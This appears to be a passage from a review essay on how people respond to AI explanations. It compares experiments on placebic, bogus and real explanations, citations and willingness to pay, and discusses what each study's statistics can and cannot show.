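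People's questionnaire answers can differ from their behaviour. In Papenmeier and colleagues' study, participants labelled 15 tweets alone and then again with a classifier's help. With the most accurate classifier, people who saw real highlights reported less trust than those who saw none (2.7 against 3.0). Yet they gave up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one in 36 percent of the possible cases, compared with 6 percent without highlights. The behavioural figures are uncertain because this classifier made so few mistakes, and the researchers recommend validating the measure. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also measures trust by whether people rely on the AI, citing doubts about the reliability of questionnaires. The loan example shows why reliance still has to be measured separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

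People may not read explanations when little is at stake. Lai and Tan paid 5 cents per review and a 40 percent bonus for a correct answer, so reading the highlights carefully could earn a participant at most 2 cents more per review. In the photocopier study, too, an empty reason worked only for small favours. If nobody reads the text, real and placebic explanations will have the same effect, and researchers may wrongly conclude that people don't care about content. To check for this, researchers can randomly vary the bonus, record how long people spend on the page and ask them afterwards what the explanation said. If the difference between the effects of real and placebic explanations grows with the bonus, people could use the content but had not thought it worth the effort.

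### Comfort or an inference about the developer

Even a well-measured presence effect may not reflect comfort. People may instead take the offer of a reason as evidence that someone built the model responsibly, as with the careful and careless developers described earlier.

People may infer something about a developer from the fact that an explanation is given. To test this, researchers can tell all participants, including those who get no explanation, that a coin toss decides whether the screen shows one. Participants then can't learn anything about the developer from whether an explanation appears. If the presence effect disappears, people were probably making that inference. If it remains, comfort is more likely, but habit could also explain it. Measuring unease before and after people see the output helps to distinguish comfort from habit, because someone who accepts an output out of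 habit may not feel any calmer.

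## Whether empty explanations are accepted as readily as real ones

Eiband and colleagues say they were the first to apply the photocopier study's three-group design to an intelligent system. In 2019 they asked 30 Germans with an IT background to plan a day's meals using a mock-up of a nutrition app, which had no algorithm behind it. The participants chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose a few kilograms and liked salad least of all. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

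Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the algorithm used the details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values, and also saw how certain the system was of its recommendation.

Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight people in each group that saw explanations thought the explanations' scope and content were just right. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, and all ten said this was because the mother disliked it. Four people in each of the other groups chose it.

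Groups of ten can reveal only very large differences, so Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, shows which differences could easily be due to chance. If placebic explanations had no effect on trust, a gap as large as two against nine would appear in fewer than one in 100 such studies. If they had no effect on the number of salads, a gap as large as none against four would appear in about one in 11. The equal number of salads in the placebic and real groups shows very little, because the margin of error on that comparison is about 43 percentage points either way.

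The placebic text about the meals was also not quite empty. It told people that they would get the best result from the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is vacuous, but the promise before it implies that another lunch would give a worse result. The four people in this group who chose the salad said that they wanted the best result for the mother. The four who chose it in the group given the real explanation cited the system's high certainty, which only that group had seen. The two groups may have chosen the salad equally often for different reasons.

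### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In their pension study, Shymanski and colleagues used much larger groups of 63 people each and measured what people learned as well as how they felt. Participants chose the age, from 62 to 70, at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their pensions. The best age depends on how long they and any spouse will live and on the size of their pensions. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the best ages after answering. One group also read a real explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another read a placebic one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money over time. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

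| Average error, in years | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had read real explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who had read placebic ones (p = .0025). Their advantage over people who had read no explanations was smaller and not significant (p = .0733), though they earned significantly higher bonuses than that group (p = .0362). Placebic explanations gave no benefit, and an equivalence test showed that the placebic group's average error was within half a year of that of the group without explanations. In an earlier study with chess puzzles, the same team also found that people did better on a test after real explanations than after placebic ones.

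Participants' ratings did not reflect how much they had learned. Satisfaction with the AI agent differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale between people who had read placebic explanations and people who had read real ones. The result only just passed the equivalence test (p = .048), and two of the three statements used to measure satisfaction were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration rather than the quality of the explanations.

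Equal satisfaction with real and placebic explanations would support the reassurance view only if both satisfied people more than no explanation did. The ratings of the agent cannot be used to test this, because the group without explanations had no agent to rate. All three groups did rate the practice round. Shymanski and colleagues expected people given placebic explanations to rate it higher than people given none, but the difference was not significant (p = .6074). People given real explanations did not rate it significantly higher than those given placebic ones (p = .4511). They rated it higher than those given none, but not significantly (p = .0811).

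The timing of the survey may have hidden some reassurance. Participants completed it after the test, when they had seen their errors and bonuses, and those with lower error were more satisfied with the practice round (the correlation between satisfaction and error was −0.39). If a placebic explanation had made someone feel well prepared, a poor test result could have removed that feeling before the survey. Refused loan applicants take no such test, so an empty reason might reassure them for longer.

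### Explanations taken from another case

Lukassen and colleagues used explanations written for a different case instead of placebic sentences. They tested two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. Each model received a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use, judged how far off the forecast was, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It always received the forecast's inputs, SHAP scores and accuracy figures, and sometimes also a written explanation of either that forecast or one for another week.

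The judgements were right in 45.0 percent of cases without a written explanation, 45.8 percent with the wrong week's explanation and 47.9 percent with the right one. These differences were not significant. Average confidence was 3.81 without a written explanation, 3.90 with the wrong week's and 3.95 with the right one. The increase over no written explanation was significant for the right explanation (p = .002) and borderline for the wrong week's (p = .051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation (p = .12).

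Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence, but their data do not fully support this. On the scale of their statistical model, the wrong explanation had about three fifths of the effect of the right one, so content might account for the rest. The total effect is also inconsistent, because in another of their experiments with the same task and information, adding the right explanation did not significantly raise confidence (p = .62).

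The researchers acknowledge that their results are only an analogue of human behaviour. They suspect that fluent text would sway people even more than it swayed the models, but no one has yet repeated the experiment with human readers.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, made a similar swap with 303 people. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website, read ChatGPT's answers and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. Some saw answers without citations, while others saw answers with one or five numbered links. For some of those shown links, the links led to pages that a web search had found for the answer, and for the rest they led to pages found for other participants' questions.

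None of these citations was a faithful explanation. The researchers' software searched for the pages after ChatGPT had written its answer, so the pages had no part in producing it. A relevant page, unlike a random one, could still help people verify the answer.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations did no better than one. They trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the main text directly compares random citations with none only for citations that people checked. In that comparison, answers with random citations had an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from 7.73 for answers with no citations (p = .38).

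Participants checked a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, although 42 percent of those who could check did so at least once. Random and relevant citations both appear as "[1]", so participants could not tell them apart without checking. The lower trust in random citations must therefore come from people who checked, unless the groups differed from the start. Someone who found one irrelevant link may also have trusted later answers less.

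People who checked an answer's citations tended to trust that answer less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as people checking because they already had doubts, but people may instead have lost trust after finding a poor source. The experiment can't separate these explanations because people chose whether to check. When comparing answers with no, one and five citations, the researchers also treated some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

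Most people in the study did not look at most citations. The results suggest that a citation can raise trust as a sign of credibility, and that its content matters to those who do look at it.

### Implausible and invented explanations

Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, tested explanations that were visibly bad. They asked 300 people to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), then to rate each claim again after seeing a supposed AI fact-checker's verdict. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw an implausible explanation, which was vague, supported a different conclusion or was about something irrelevant, such as cats when the claim concerned humans. The last group saw the verdict with a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so the plausible explanations often argued persuasively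 for something false.

Averaged over the ten claims, 58 percent of people moved towards the AI's verdict with no explanation, 60 percent with an implausible one and 69 percent with a plausible one. The shares who changed their minds about whether the claim was true were 24, 25 and 35 percent respectively. Compared with no explanation, plausible explanations made people significantly more likely to move towards the verdict on five of the ten claims, while implausible explanations did so on only one.

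These figures do not support the idea that people accept any reason they are given. Adding a bad reason to the verdict changed almost nothing, while a better reason persuaded about nine more people in every hundred. But an explanation about cats is worse than an empty one. In the group given implausible explanations, 29 percent of participants complained that the answers did not match the questions, and their irritation could have cancelled out any comfort they took from having a reason. An empty explanation such as "because the algorithm calculated it" might have done slightly better.

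About a fifth of the people who had seen only verdicts later said they wanted an explanation so they could assess the AI's recommendation. The informational view would predict this, although these same people had mostly followed the verdicts without an explanation.

Explanations can also sound reasonable but be made up. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues call these "bogus explanations" in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023). They had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them an AI's guesses and let them change their answers. The AI was fake, and its guesses were right half the time. Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each guess, which ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

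Spillner and colleagues report, on thin evidence, that people given bogus explanations followed the AI slightly less, which would contradict the reassurance view. Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. But when the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched 8 percent of the time on average, and the researchers found no statistical difference. The people with explanations had also done better before they saw the AI's guesses (70 percent correct versus 63 percent), so they had less reason to change their answers.

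What people said about the AI suggested the opposite. Median trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was −0.22 with bogus explanations and −0.55 without, although only 31 people filled in this questionnaire. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, only two called them implausible, and none remarked that some mentioned things the AI could not have known, such as the singer's delivery. The study had no group that saw real explanations, so it cannot show whether those would have earned more trust.

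The content of an explanation sometimes affects how people feel about an AI. According to Shymanski and colleagues, a 2019 study by Nourani and colleagues found that confidence differed significantly between people who saw meaningful heatmaps over images and people who saw meaningless ones.

### Who gives the reason

The empty reason at the photocopier came from a person, and one from a machine may work less well. *In AI we trust?* (Liu, 2021) compared no explanation, an empty or "placebic" explanation, and one that made the decision transparent. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Liu found that placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. Shymanski and colleagues describe a similar result from Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that placebic explanations for removing online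 comments made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

Liu's result fits the suggestion that an empty reason at the photocopier worked as a sign of consideration, since a person can show consideration more convincingly than software can. It fits less well with the idea that people are simply soothed by anything in the form of a reason, because then the same words should work whoever wrote them. If the first explanation is right, "we looked at your application carefully" might calm a refused applicant if a loan officer had signed it and fail if it appeared under a model's label. The result is hard to square with the nutrition app study, where placebic sentences that openly mentioned "the algorithm" were associated with much higher trust. Perhaps the app study's participants, who all worked with or had studied computers, were unusually well disposed towards algorithms.

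### Who reads it

The reassurance view also predicts that anxious people will gain most from an empty explanation. Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) found something closer to the opposite in *The Drawback of Insight*. About 225 people looked at 60 heavily blurred photographs and rated how far they agreed with an AI's label for each. Some saw only the label, while others saw either an empty ("placebic") explanation, such as "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy", or a real one that mentioned the gold cup and the square white base. Four fifths of the labels were right.

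People who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other unpleasant emotions, agreed with the AI more when it gave no explanation, and so did people who were uncomfortable with everyday technology. On the seven-point agreement scale, each additional point of neuroticism lowered the effect of a placebic (empty) explanation by 0.15 and that of a real one by 0.13. Each additional point of comfort with technology raised these effects by 0.21 and 0.27, respectively.

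The figures for placebic and real explanations are so similar that anxious people seem to have reacted more to the extra text than to what it said. If so, the mere presence of an explanation affected them, but in the opposite direction from what reassurance would predict, even though they had the most unease to relieve. Pias and colleagues suggest that more text overwhelms them. The differences are small, and agreement does not measure calm, so an anxious person might agree less and still feel better. Shymanski and colleagues cite this study as evidence that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement, but Pias and colleagues report no such overall effect.

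Training in AI makes a difference too. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, showed videos of three robots fetching food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves and differed only in what they displayed. One gave reasons for its moves, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another stated only what it was doing ("I will stand still"). The third displayed five long, unlabeled decimal numbers. These were its estimates of how good each possible action was, and they determined its moves, but viewers couldn't know this or tell which number belonged to which action.

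The viewers were 96 students on an AI course and 83 online workers with no background in AI or programming. They ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, on confidence that they could do the job, and on willingness to give them another chance after a failure. The AI students ranked the robot that gave reasons above both others on all five measures. Friendliness was the only measure on which the online workers ranked it above the robot that just announced its actions, such as "I will stand still". They ranked the two about equally on confidence.

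The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but considered it more intelligent (p = .011). The online workers showed no preference among the robots on intelligence and ranked the one with the numbers last on every other measure. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, the AI students more than the online workers.

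So an explanation that one reader finds empty may impress another, and expertise does not reliably prevent this. A credit analyst could be more impressed by a column of SHAP values than the applicant is, even if neither can use it. The study is a limited test of reassurance because every robot displayed something and the viewers had to rank all three without ties. The students and the online workers may also have differed in ways other than their training.

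### The results side by side

The table lists the presence and content effects that can be estimated from these experiments. For Sergeeva and colleagues, it uses the implausible explanations in place of placebic ones.

| Study | Design | Sample | Outcome | Presence effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | None, placebic or real; nutrition app | 30 people | Agree that they trust the algorithm | From 2 to 9 in 10 | From 9 to 10 in 10 |
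| | | | Choose the disliked salad | From 0 to 4 in 10 | None (4 in 10 in both) |
| Shymanski and colleagues | None, placebic or real; pension decisions | 189 people | Test error | None beyond half a year | 0.53 years smaller |
| | | | Satisfaction with practice | Not significant | Not significant |
| Sergeeva and colleagues | None, implausible or plausible; health claims | 300 people | Move towards the AI's verdict | About 2 points | About 9 points |
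| Pias and colleagues | None, placebic or real; blurred photographs | About 225 people | Agreement with the AI | Lower in anxious people | No overall figure |
| Ding and colleagues | No, random or relevant citations; chatbot answers | 303 people | Stated trust | None for random citations that people checked | Higher for relevant citations |
| Spillner and colleagues | None or bogus; Eurovision songs | 80 people | Switch to the AI's answer | None (8% in both) | Not tested |
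| Ehsan and colleagues | Reasons, plain statements or numbers; robots | 179 people | Rankings of the robots | Not tested | Reasons preferred by AI students on all counts, by others only for friendliness |
| Lukassen and colleagues | None, wrong case or right case; electricity forecasts | 2 language models | Stated confidence | 0.09 points (p = .051) | 0.05 points (p = .12) |

Empty explanations come closest to matching the effect of real ones when researchers ask people how they feel about a system. They do worse when the outcome depends on the explanation's content, such as when people have to learn a rule or decide whether to believe a claim. Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews is a partial exception, because random highlights produced most of the accuracy gain that real ones did.

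The evidence that people rate an empty explanation above no explanation is much weaker than the evidence that they rate it about as highly as a real one. Only the smallest study, with ten people per group, found a large effect of giving any explanation at all. The studies of 80, 189 and 300 people found little or none. In several comparisons where real and empty explanations did equally well, neither clearly did better than no explanation. If people took comfort from any reason they were given, one would expect both to do better.

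None of these researchers measured unease before and after an explanation, and none of their participants was waiting for a decision about their own loan, job or diagnosis. The experiments also gave people explanations whether or not they wanted them, so the results show how people react to explanations but not how much they would give up to get them.

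## What people choose and pay for when explanations are optional

People give up nothing by rating an explanation highly, but if they have to ask for it, spend time reading it or pay for it, they must decide whether it is worth the trouble. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of how people value AI-generated text, similarly argues that surveys measure attitudes well but predict behaviour poorly because respondents give up nothing by answering. Some researchers have therefore made explanations optional and recorded who asks for them, how much people offer to pay and how long they spend on them.

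Interest in explanations can fall when they have a price, even a hypothetical one. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) found that rejected applicants strongly wanted explanations, but only 25 percent said they would pay more than 20 Australian dollars for their ideal explanation of a past rejection. The Technical University of Munich describes a similar pattern in a study where people chose between personal AI assistants that differed in several features, which let researchers infer how much each feature mattered. People valued explainable AI, but minor costs were enough to offset its value.

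People who offer little money for an explanation may still care about getting one. Some of the rejected applicants felt they had earned an explanation by applying, and some were disgusted by the idea of putting a price on one. A respondent who offered 10 dollars wrote that recruiters should "pay jobseekers the courtesy of replying". Willingness to pay is therefore a better measure of how much loan officers value explanations than of how much the applicants they refuse do.

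In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people offered significantly more for an algorithm's investment advice if it came with a general explanation or one based on the algorithm's performance. They also offered more when the explanation was based on features, but that increase was only marginally significant. Offers did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. People may have paid more for what they learned or simply for being given a reason. A group given placebic explanations, which offer a reason but no real information, would have helped to separate the two.

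### How the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure works

If researchers charge people whatever they say they would pay for an explanation, people have a reason to understate what it is worth to them. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure removes this reason by using a random draw, rather than their bid, to set the price.

Suppose the explanation is worth 20 cents to a loan officer, and the price can be anything from 0 to 50 cents with equal probability. If she bids 30 cents and the price is 25, she pays 5 cents more than the explanation is worth to her. If she bids 10 cents and the price is 15, she misses a purchase that would have left her 5 cents better off. *DeePay*, which used the procedure to price consumer products, gives the same two reasons for bidding one's true value. In general, if *v* is the value, *b* the bid and *m* the highest possible price, her expected gain is

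G(b) = (vb − b²/2) / m

This is largest when b = v. A bid of 20 cents gives the officer an expected gain of 4 cents.

However, a wrong bid costs her little. If she bids 10 cents too low or too high, at 10 or 30 cents, her expected gain is 3 cents, only 1 cent less than with the best bid. She may not think it worth the effort to work out the best bid, and she may also misunderstand the procedure.

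Many people do bid wrongly. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 people a virtual object that they could keep or sell. It was worth 60 units of experimental money to half of them and 30 to the other half, and each person knew what it was worth to them. The best strategy was to ask for almost exactly that value, but only 13 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second did so. The two groups asked for an average of 73 and 54 units, respectively. People who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to ask for the best price.

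Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, found similar mistakes in an earlier experiment and warned against treating every choice as a true preference. Späth is more positive about comparing prices, because people asked for higher prices when the object was worth more. But the average prices differed by only 19 units when the values differed by 30. A bid of 15 cents for an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is worth 15 cents to the bidder, but a difference between two groups' bids is better evidence that one group values it more.

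### Loan officers who avoid explanations

The most direct evidence on whether people choose explanations comes from *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), a study by Harvard Business School economist Alex Chan. He first released it as a working paper in 2025. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real $10,000 loans for unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) puts the number of participants at 2,512.

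Each participant considered two borrowers. The AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both loans. Under Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the lender would carry out a randomly selected participant's decision, so participants had reason to take the choice seriously.

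Chan varied whether participants had a financial interest in repayment. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, some received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others could earn $1.00 depending on whether the loan was repaid. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. Chan planned to let only about a quarter of participants choose whether to see the prediction, so these percentages don't describe the same people making both choices.

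The prediction gave participants most of what they needed to earn the bonus. Once they knew that one borrower had a less than 10 percent chance of default and the other more than 90 percent, an explanation was unlikely to change which loan looked more profitable. The difference between 80 and 45 percent therefore does not show that people dislike information. Many of those who asked for an explanation probably had another motive, such as curiosity or a wish to know whether the model was fair.

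Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction but less likely to ask for the explanation. Altiorem reports a difference of 8.8 percentage points between the two pay groups in avoiding explanations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports a difference of about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness. The difference almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with a detail that should not matter, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. It also shrank when Chan described the explanations as purely financial.

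People with a repayment bonus avoided explanations mainly when they might learn that the AI had counted race or gender against a borrower. If they had skipped explanations only to save time, or because they trusted the prediction more, they would also have skipped explanations about phone numbers.

But the pay difference explains only a small part of the avoidance. About half of all participants skipped the explanation, including many with a fixed bonus, who had no money to lose by approving both loans. Some may have had other reasons to avoid an unpleasant discovery, and others may just have been uninterested or in a hurry.

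### Why avoidance fits neither simple view

People with a repayment bonus avoided free explanations whose content might trouble them. If they valued explanations only for making better decisions, they would have had no reason to do this beyond the effort of reading. The avoidance also doesn't fit the idea that people find any reason reassuring, because these people would then have welcomed one that made them more comfortable with following the AI. They must have expected the explanations to be informative, since an empty one such as "because the algorithm calculated it" would contain nothing to trouble them.

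Suppose an officer expects to earn 40 cents more by following the AI than by approving both loans. She thinks there is an even chance that the AI used race, and knowingly following it if it did would trouble her as much as losing 60 cents. If she skips the explanation, she follows the AI and keeps the 40 cents. If she reads it, half the time she will learn that the AI used race and approve both loans to avoid the guilt, giving up the 40 cents. Reading the explanation therefore lowers her average gain to 20 cents. An officer with a fixed bonus has no such gain to protect, and neither officer has a reason to avoid an explanation about a phone number.

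The example assumes that a suspicion troubles her much less than knowledge. If an even chance of discrimination made her feel half as guilty as knowing about it would, following the AI without an explanation would be worth only 10 cents to her (40 minus 30). Reading the explanation would still be worth 20 cents, so she would want to read it. The avoidance in Chan's experiment makes sense if people can ignore an unconfirmed suspicion. In terms of the three motives for seeking information, the explanation's negative emotional value can outweigh its usefulness.

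When participants did see an explanation showing that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, they were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal allocation of loans, according to Altiorem. The result stayed the same after Chan accounted for how accurate they thought the AI was, so they seem to have objected to the reason for the prediction even if they believed the prediction. An officer who wanted to keep her bonus with a clear conscience was therefore right to think that an explanation could make this harder.

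Other participants disapproved of people who avoided explanations. Chan also let participants reduce another participant's bonus, paying one cent for every dollar they took away. On average they took 13.3 percent of the earnings of people with a repayment bonus who had accepted biased recommendations. The penalties were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered. This is closer to the view that explanations are owed, since participants seem to have thought that decision-makers had a duty to look. Those who skipped the explanation may also have wanted an excuse to offer others, so the results can't show whether they were protecting their conscience or their reputation.

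Refused borrowers have the opposite interest. Officers would rather not read the part of an explanation that might reveal discrimination, but that part would best help an applicant contest the decision. If a bank makes explanations optional for its staff, few officers could therefore open them in the cases where applicants most need someone to.

### When people undervalue a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment, the bidding experiment described earlier, removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants bid for a one-line explanation of a "high risk" label, then bid again after reading a private note with a harmless reason for the borrower's employment gap. The note should have made the explanation more valuable, as in the earlier loan example.

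The amount people offered fell by 25.6 percent after they read the note. Among people who also received a guide to how the note and explanation fit together, it rose by 23.7 percent. At those rates, a first bid of 20 cents would have dropped to about 15 cents after the note alone, or risen to about 25 cents with the guide.

Chan attributes the fall to a failure of contingent reasoning, or working out what one would do in each possible case before knowing which case is true. Here, a participant has to realize before she bids that she will learn from the explanation whether the note matters. Many people may instead have felt that they had already learned what they wanted to know about the gap from the note, and so had less to learn from the explanation.

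The order of the bids may explain some of the fall, because everyone in Chan's registered design first bid without the note. People may offer less the second time because their curiosity has faded or because they understand the bidding better. A group that bid twice without ever seeing the note would show how much bids fall without it.

But order alone is unlikely to explain why one group's bids fell and the other's rose, because both groups bid in the same order. Suppose bidding a second time lowers every bid by 10 percent. The note would then have lowered bids by about 17 percent without the guide and raised them by about 37 percent with it. Even if the order caused the entire fall of 25.6 percent, people without the guide would still have undervalued the explanation, because the note should have raised their bids and would have added nothing.

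The rise in demand after the guide suggests that people will pay for an explanation once they see that it is useful. This supports the informational view. It also shows why low demand is poor evidence against that view, since people can want useful information and fail to recognise it. However, the guide may have worked partly because it led people to think the researcher valued the explanation.

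### Paying for an explanation after the decision

Chan tests more directly whether people want explanations for some reason other than using them to make a prediction, by comparing people who would see a purchased explanation before their final prediction with people who would see it only afterwards. Chan planned for 1,000 participants, 250 in each of the four combinations of timing and guide.

If people who would see the explanation afterwards offered nearly as much as the others, most of the price would reflect curiosity, comfort or something similar. If they offered almost nothing, usefulness would be the main motive. The abstract of Chan's paper and the summaries by the Harvard Business School AI Institute and Altiorem don't include separate results for these groups, so this part of the question remains open.

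The missing result also affects how to read the 25.6 percent fall. If that figure includes people who would see the explanation only after deciding, some of the fall may not reflect a mistake. The note could not make the explanation more useful to them, and it may have satisfied some of their curiosity about the gap.

Bids made before the note are also hard to interpret. Chan planned to treat them as a measure of curiosity and a "sense of control" when judging a prediction. A person who pays for a sense of control may want real influence over the result or just the feeling of it, and only the feeling would count as reassurance. Some people may also have wrongly believed that the line would improve their prediction even without the note.

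### Explanations after a surprise

People may value explanations more when an AI system does something they did not expect. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 people on a fictitious dating website. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the participants were single Americans who answered questions about themselves and what they wanted in a partner. The site told them that it normally produced five "Top Picks", then showed them two, five or ten.

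The site promised five picks but showed two, five or ten. In each case, participants received a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a brief one or none. Detailed explanations increased both trust and people's sense that they understood the system when the site showed two or ten picks. Brief explanations worked better when it showed five.

People who get too few matches may want an explanation because they feel uneasy and fear that something is wrong with them. The effect of getting too many is more informative, because explanations that only soothed disappointment should have done little for people who got ten matches. Penn State quotes Sun as saying that the team had expected these people to be satisfied, but she thought they were curious. Her co-author S. Shyam Sundar suggested instead that people who get more matches than expected may worry that their criteria are too indiscriminate.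 If so, the explanations may have relieved unease in both cases.

The two accounts of the study also differ on the ten-match condition. The journal abstract reports that detailed explanations helped there, whereas Penn State says a simple explanation was enough and only people who got too few matches needed detail. Each of the nine conditions had only about 25 people, so a difference between two kinds of explanation would be hard to measure precisely.

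Participants could ask for more information about their results, but neither account reports how many did. The reported outcomes are ratings of trust and understanding after an explanation, so they are only indirect evidence of when people want one.

Explanations can protect a system from criticism after it surprises people. In *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), software called the E-meter rated how positive or negative people's writing was. The more its rating differed from their own, the less accurate they thought it was, but this drop was smaller when the software showed how it worked. Showing this lowered perceived accuracy overall and raised it only when the difference was large. People may have learned why the rating was reasonable, or the explanation may have made them more forgiving of an error.

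### When people read explanations

Even a free explanation takes time to read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured how long people spent on explanations, after finding that many participants in their experiments had given them little attention. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw which facts had influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

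People took about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. This was also true of people who saw no explanation, so some of the time saved came from having less to reconsider, not from skipping the explanation. People who took longer over their first choice also took longer over their final one, perhaps because they were less sure of the answer.

A hidden check gave more direct evidence that people were not reading closely. Spillner and colleagues put an instruction inside one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those shown it did not follow it. But the check covered only the easiest case, in which participants had already chosen the right answer and the AI had agreed with them. The researchers also concede that they hid the instruction too well. The result shows how little attention people pay when nothing seems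 wrong, but the study had no similar check for cases in which the AI disagreed.

Skipping an explanation can be sensible when the AI agrees with you. Participants were right 65.5 percent of the time on their own, and the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. If their errors were independent, an answer they shared would be right about 84 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the AI would be right only about 59 percent of the time, so an explanation would be much more likely to change which answer was best. But people and models often make the same mistakes, and people who skip the explanation whenever the AI agrees with them will miss those mistakes.

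Spillner and colleagues suggest that people read explanations when they expect to find something new, such as after the AI contradicts them. This fits the research on "why" questions, in which surprise prompts curiosity, but expecting to learn something predicts curiosity more consistently. People contradicted by an AI may also feel uneasy and want reassurance, but if any reason were enough to reassure them, they would not need to read closely. The analysis was exploratory because the researchers had designed the experiments for other questions. Participants also could not choose whether to see an explanation.

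An explanation's format also affected how people used it, even though all three formats gave the same kind of information. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw highlights took 1.9 times as long to make their final choice, those who saw a bar chart took 3.2 times as long, and those who saw a text took 4.0 times as long. When the AI disagreed with them, bar charts and texts made people significantly more likely to switch to its answer, while highlights did not. The longer formats may have persuaded people because they read more of the content, or because a fuller explanation looked more credible. Spillner and colleagues describe something similar in their own use of language models, where they often notice that an answer has a source without much considering what the source contains.

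People may skip an explanation for very different reasons. A loan officer may expect to learn nothing from it because the model's prediction matches her own judgement, or she may fear learning that the model used the applicant's race. A bank that records only how often its staff open explanations cannot tell these reasons apart. It could also compare how often they open one when the prediction agrees with their first judgement and when it does not, and test whether a bonus for repaid loans makes them open fewer.

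## Whether explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones

If a loan officer gets useful information from a model's explanations, she should follow the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. If the explanations only reassure her, she should follow it more often in both cases.

Acceptance of both right and wrong outputs could also rise because most explanations give reasons for the output they accompany. Suppose the model wrongly labels an applicant "high risk" and the officer reads "two-year employment gap". The gap is real and gives her a reason to agree, so she is more likely to accept the mistake. She is responding to the content, and "because the algorithm calculated it" might not have persuaded her. So if acceptance rises equally for right and wrong outputs, the explanations did not help people tell the two apart, but people may have been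 persuaded by the content rather than comforted.

### The average effect on decisions

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from experiments in which people made decisions with help from AI. According to Guo and colleagues, roughly half of those results involved an explanation, and explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

An average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by *g* points when the model is right and lowers it by *l* points when the model is wrong. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, the net effect is

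p·g − (1 − p)·l

Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy by 3 points when the model is right and lowers it by 7 when the model is wrong. It has no net effect if the model is right 70 percent of the time, but would help with a more accurate model and do harm with a less accurate one. In general, a gain of g and a loss of l cancel out when the model's accuracy is p = l/(g + l), so the average effect across many experiments depends partly on how accurate the researchers made their models.

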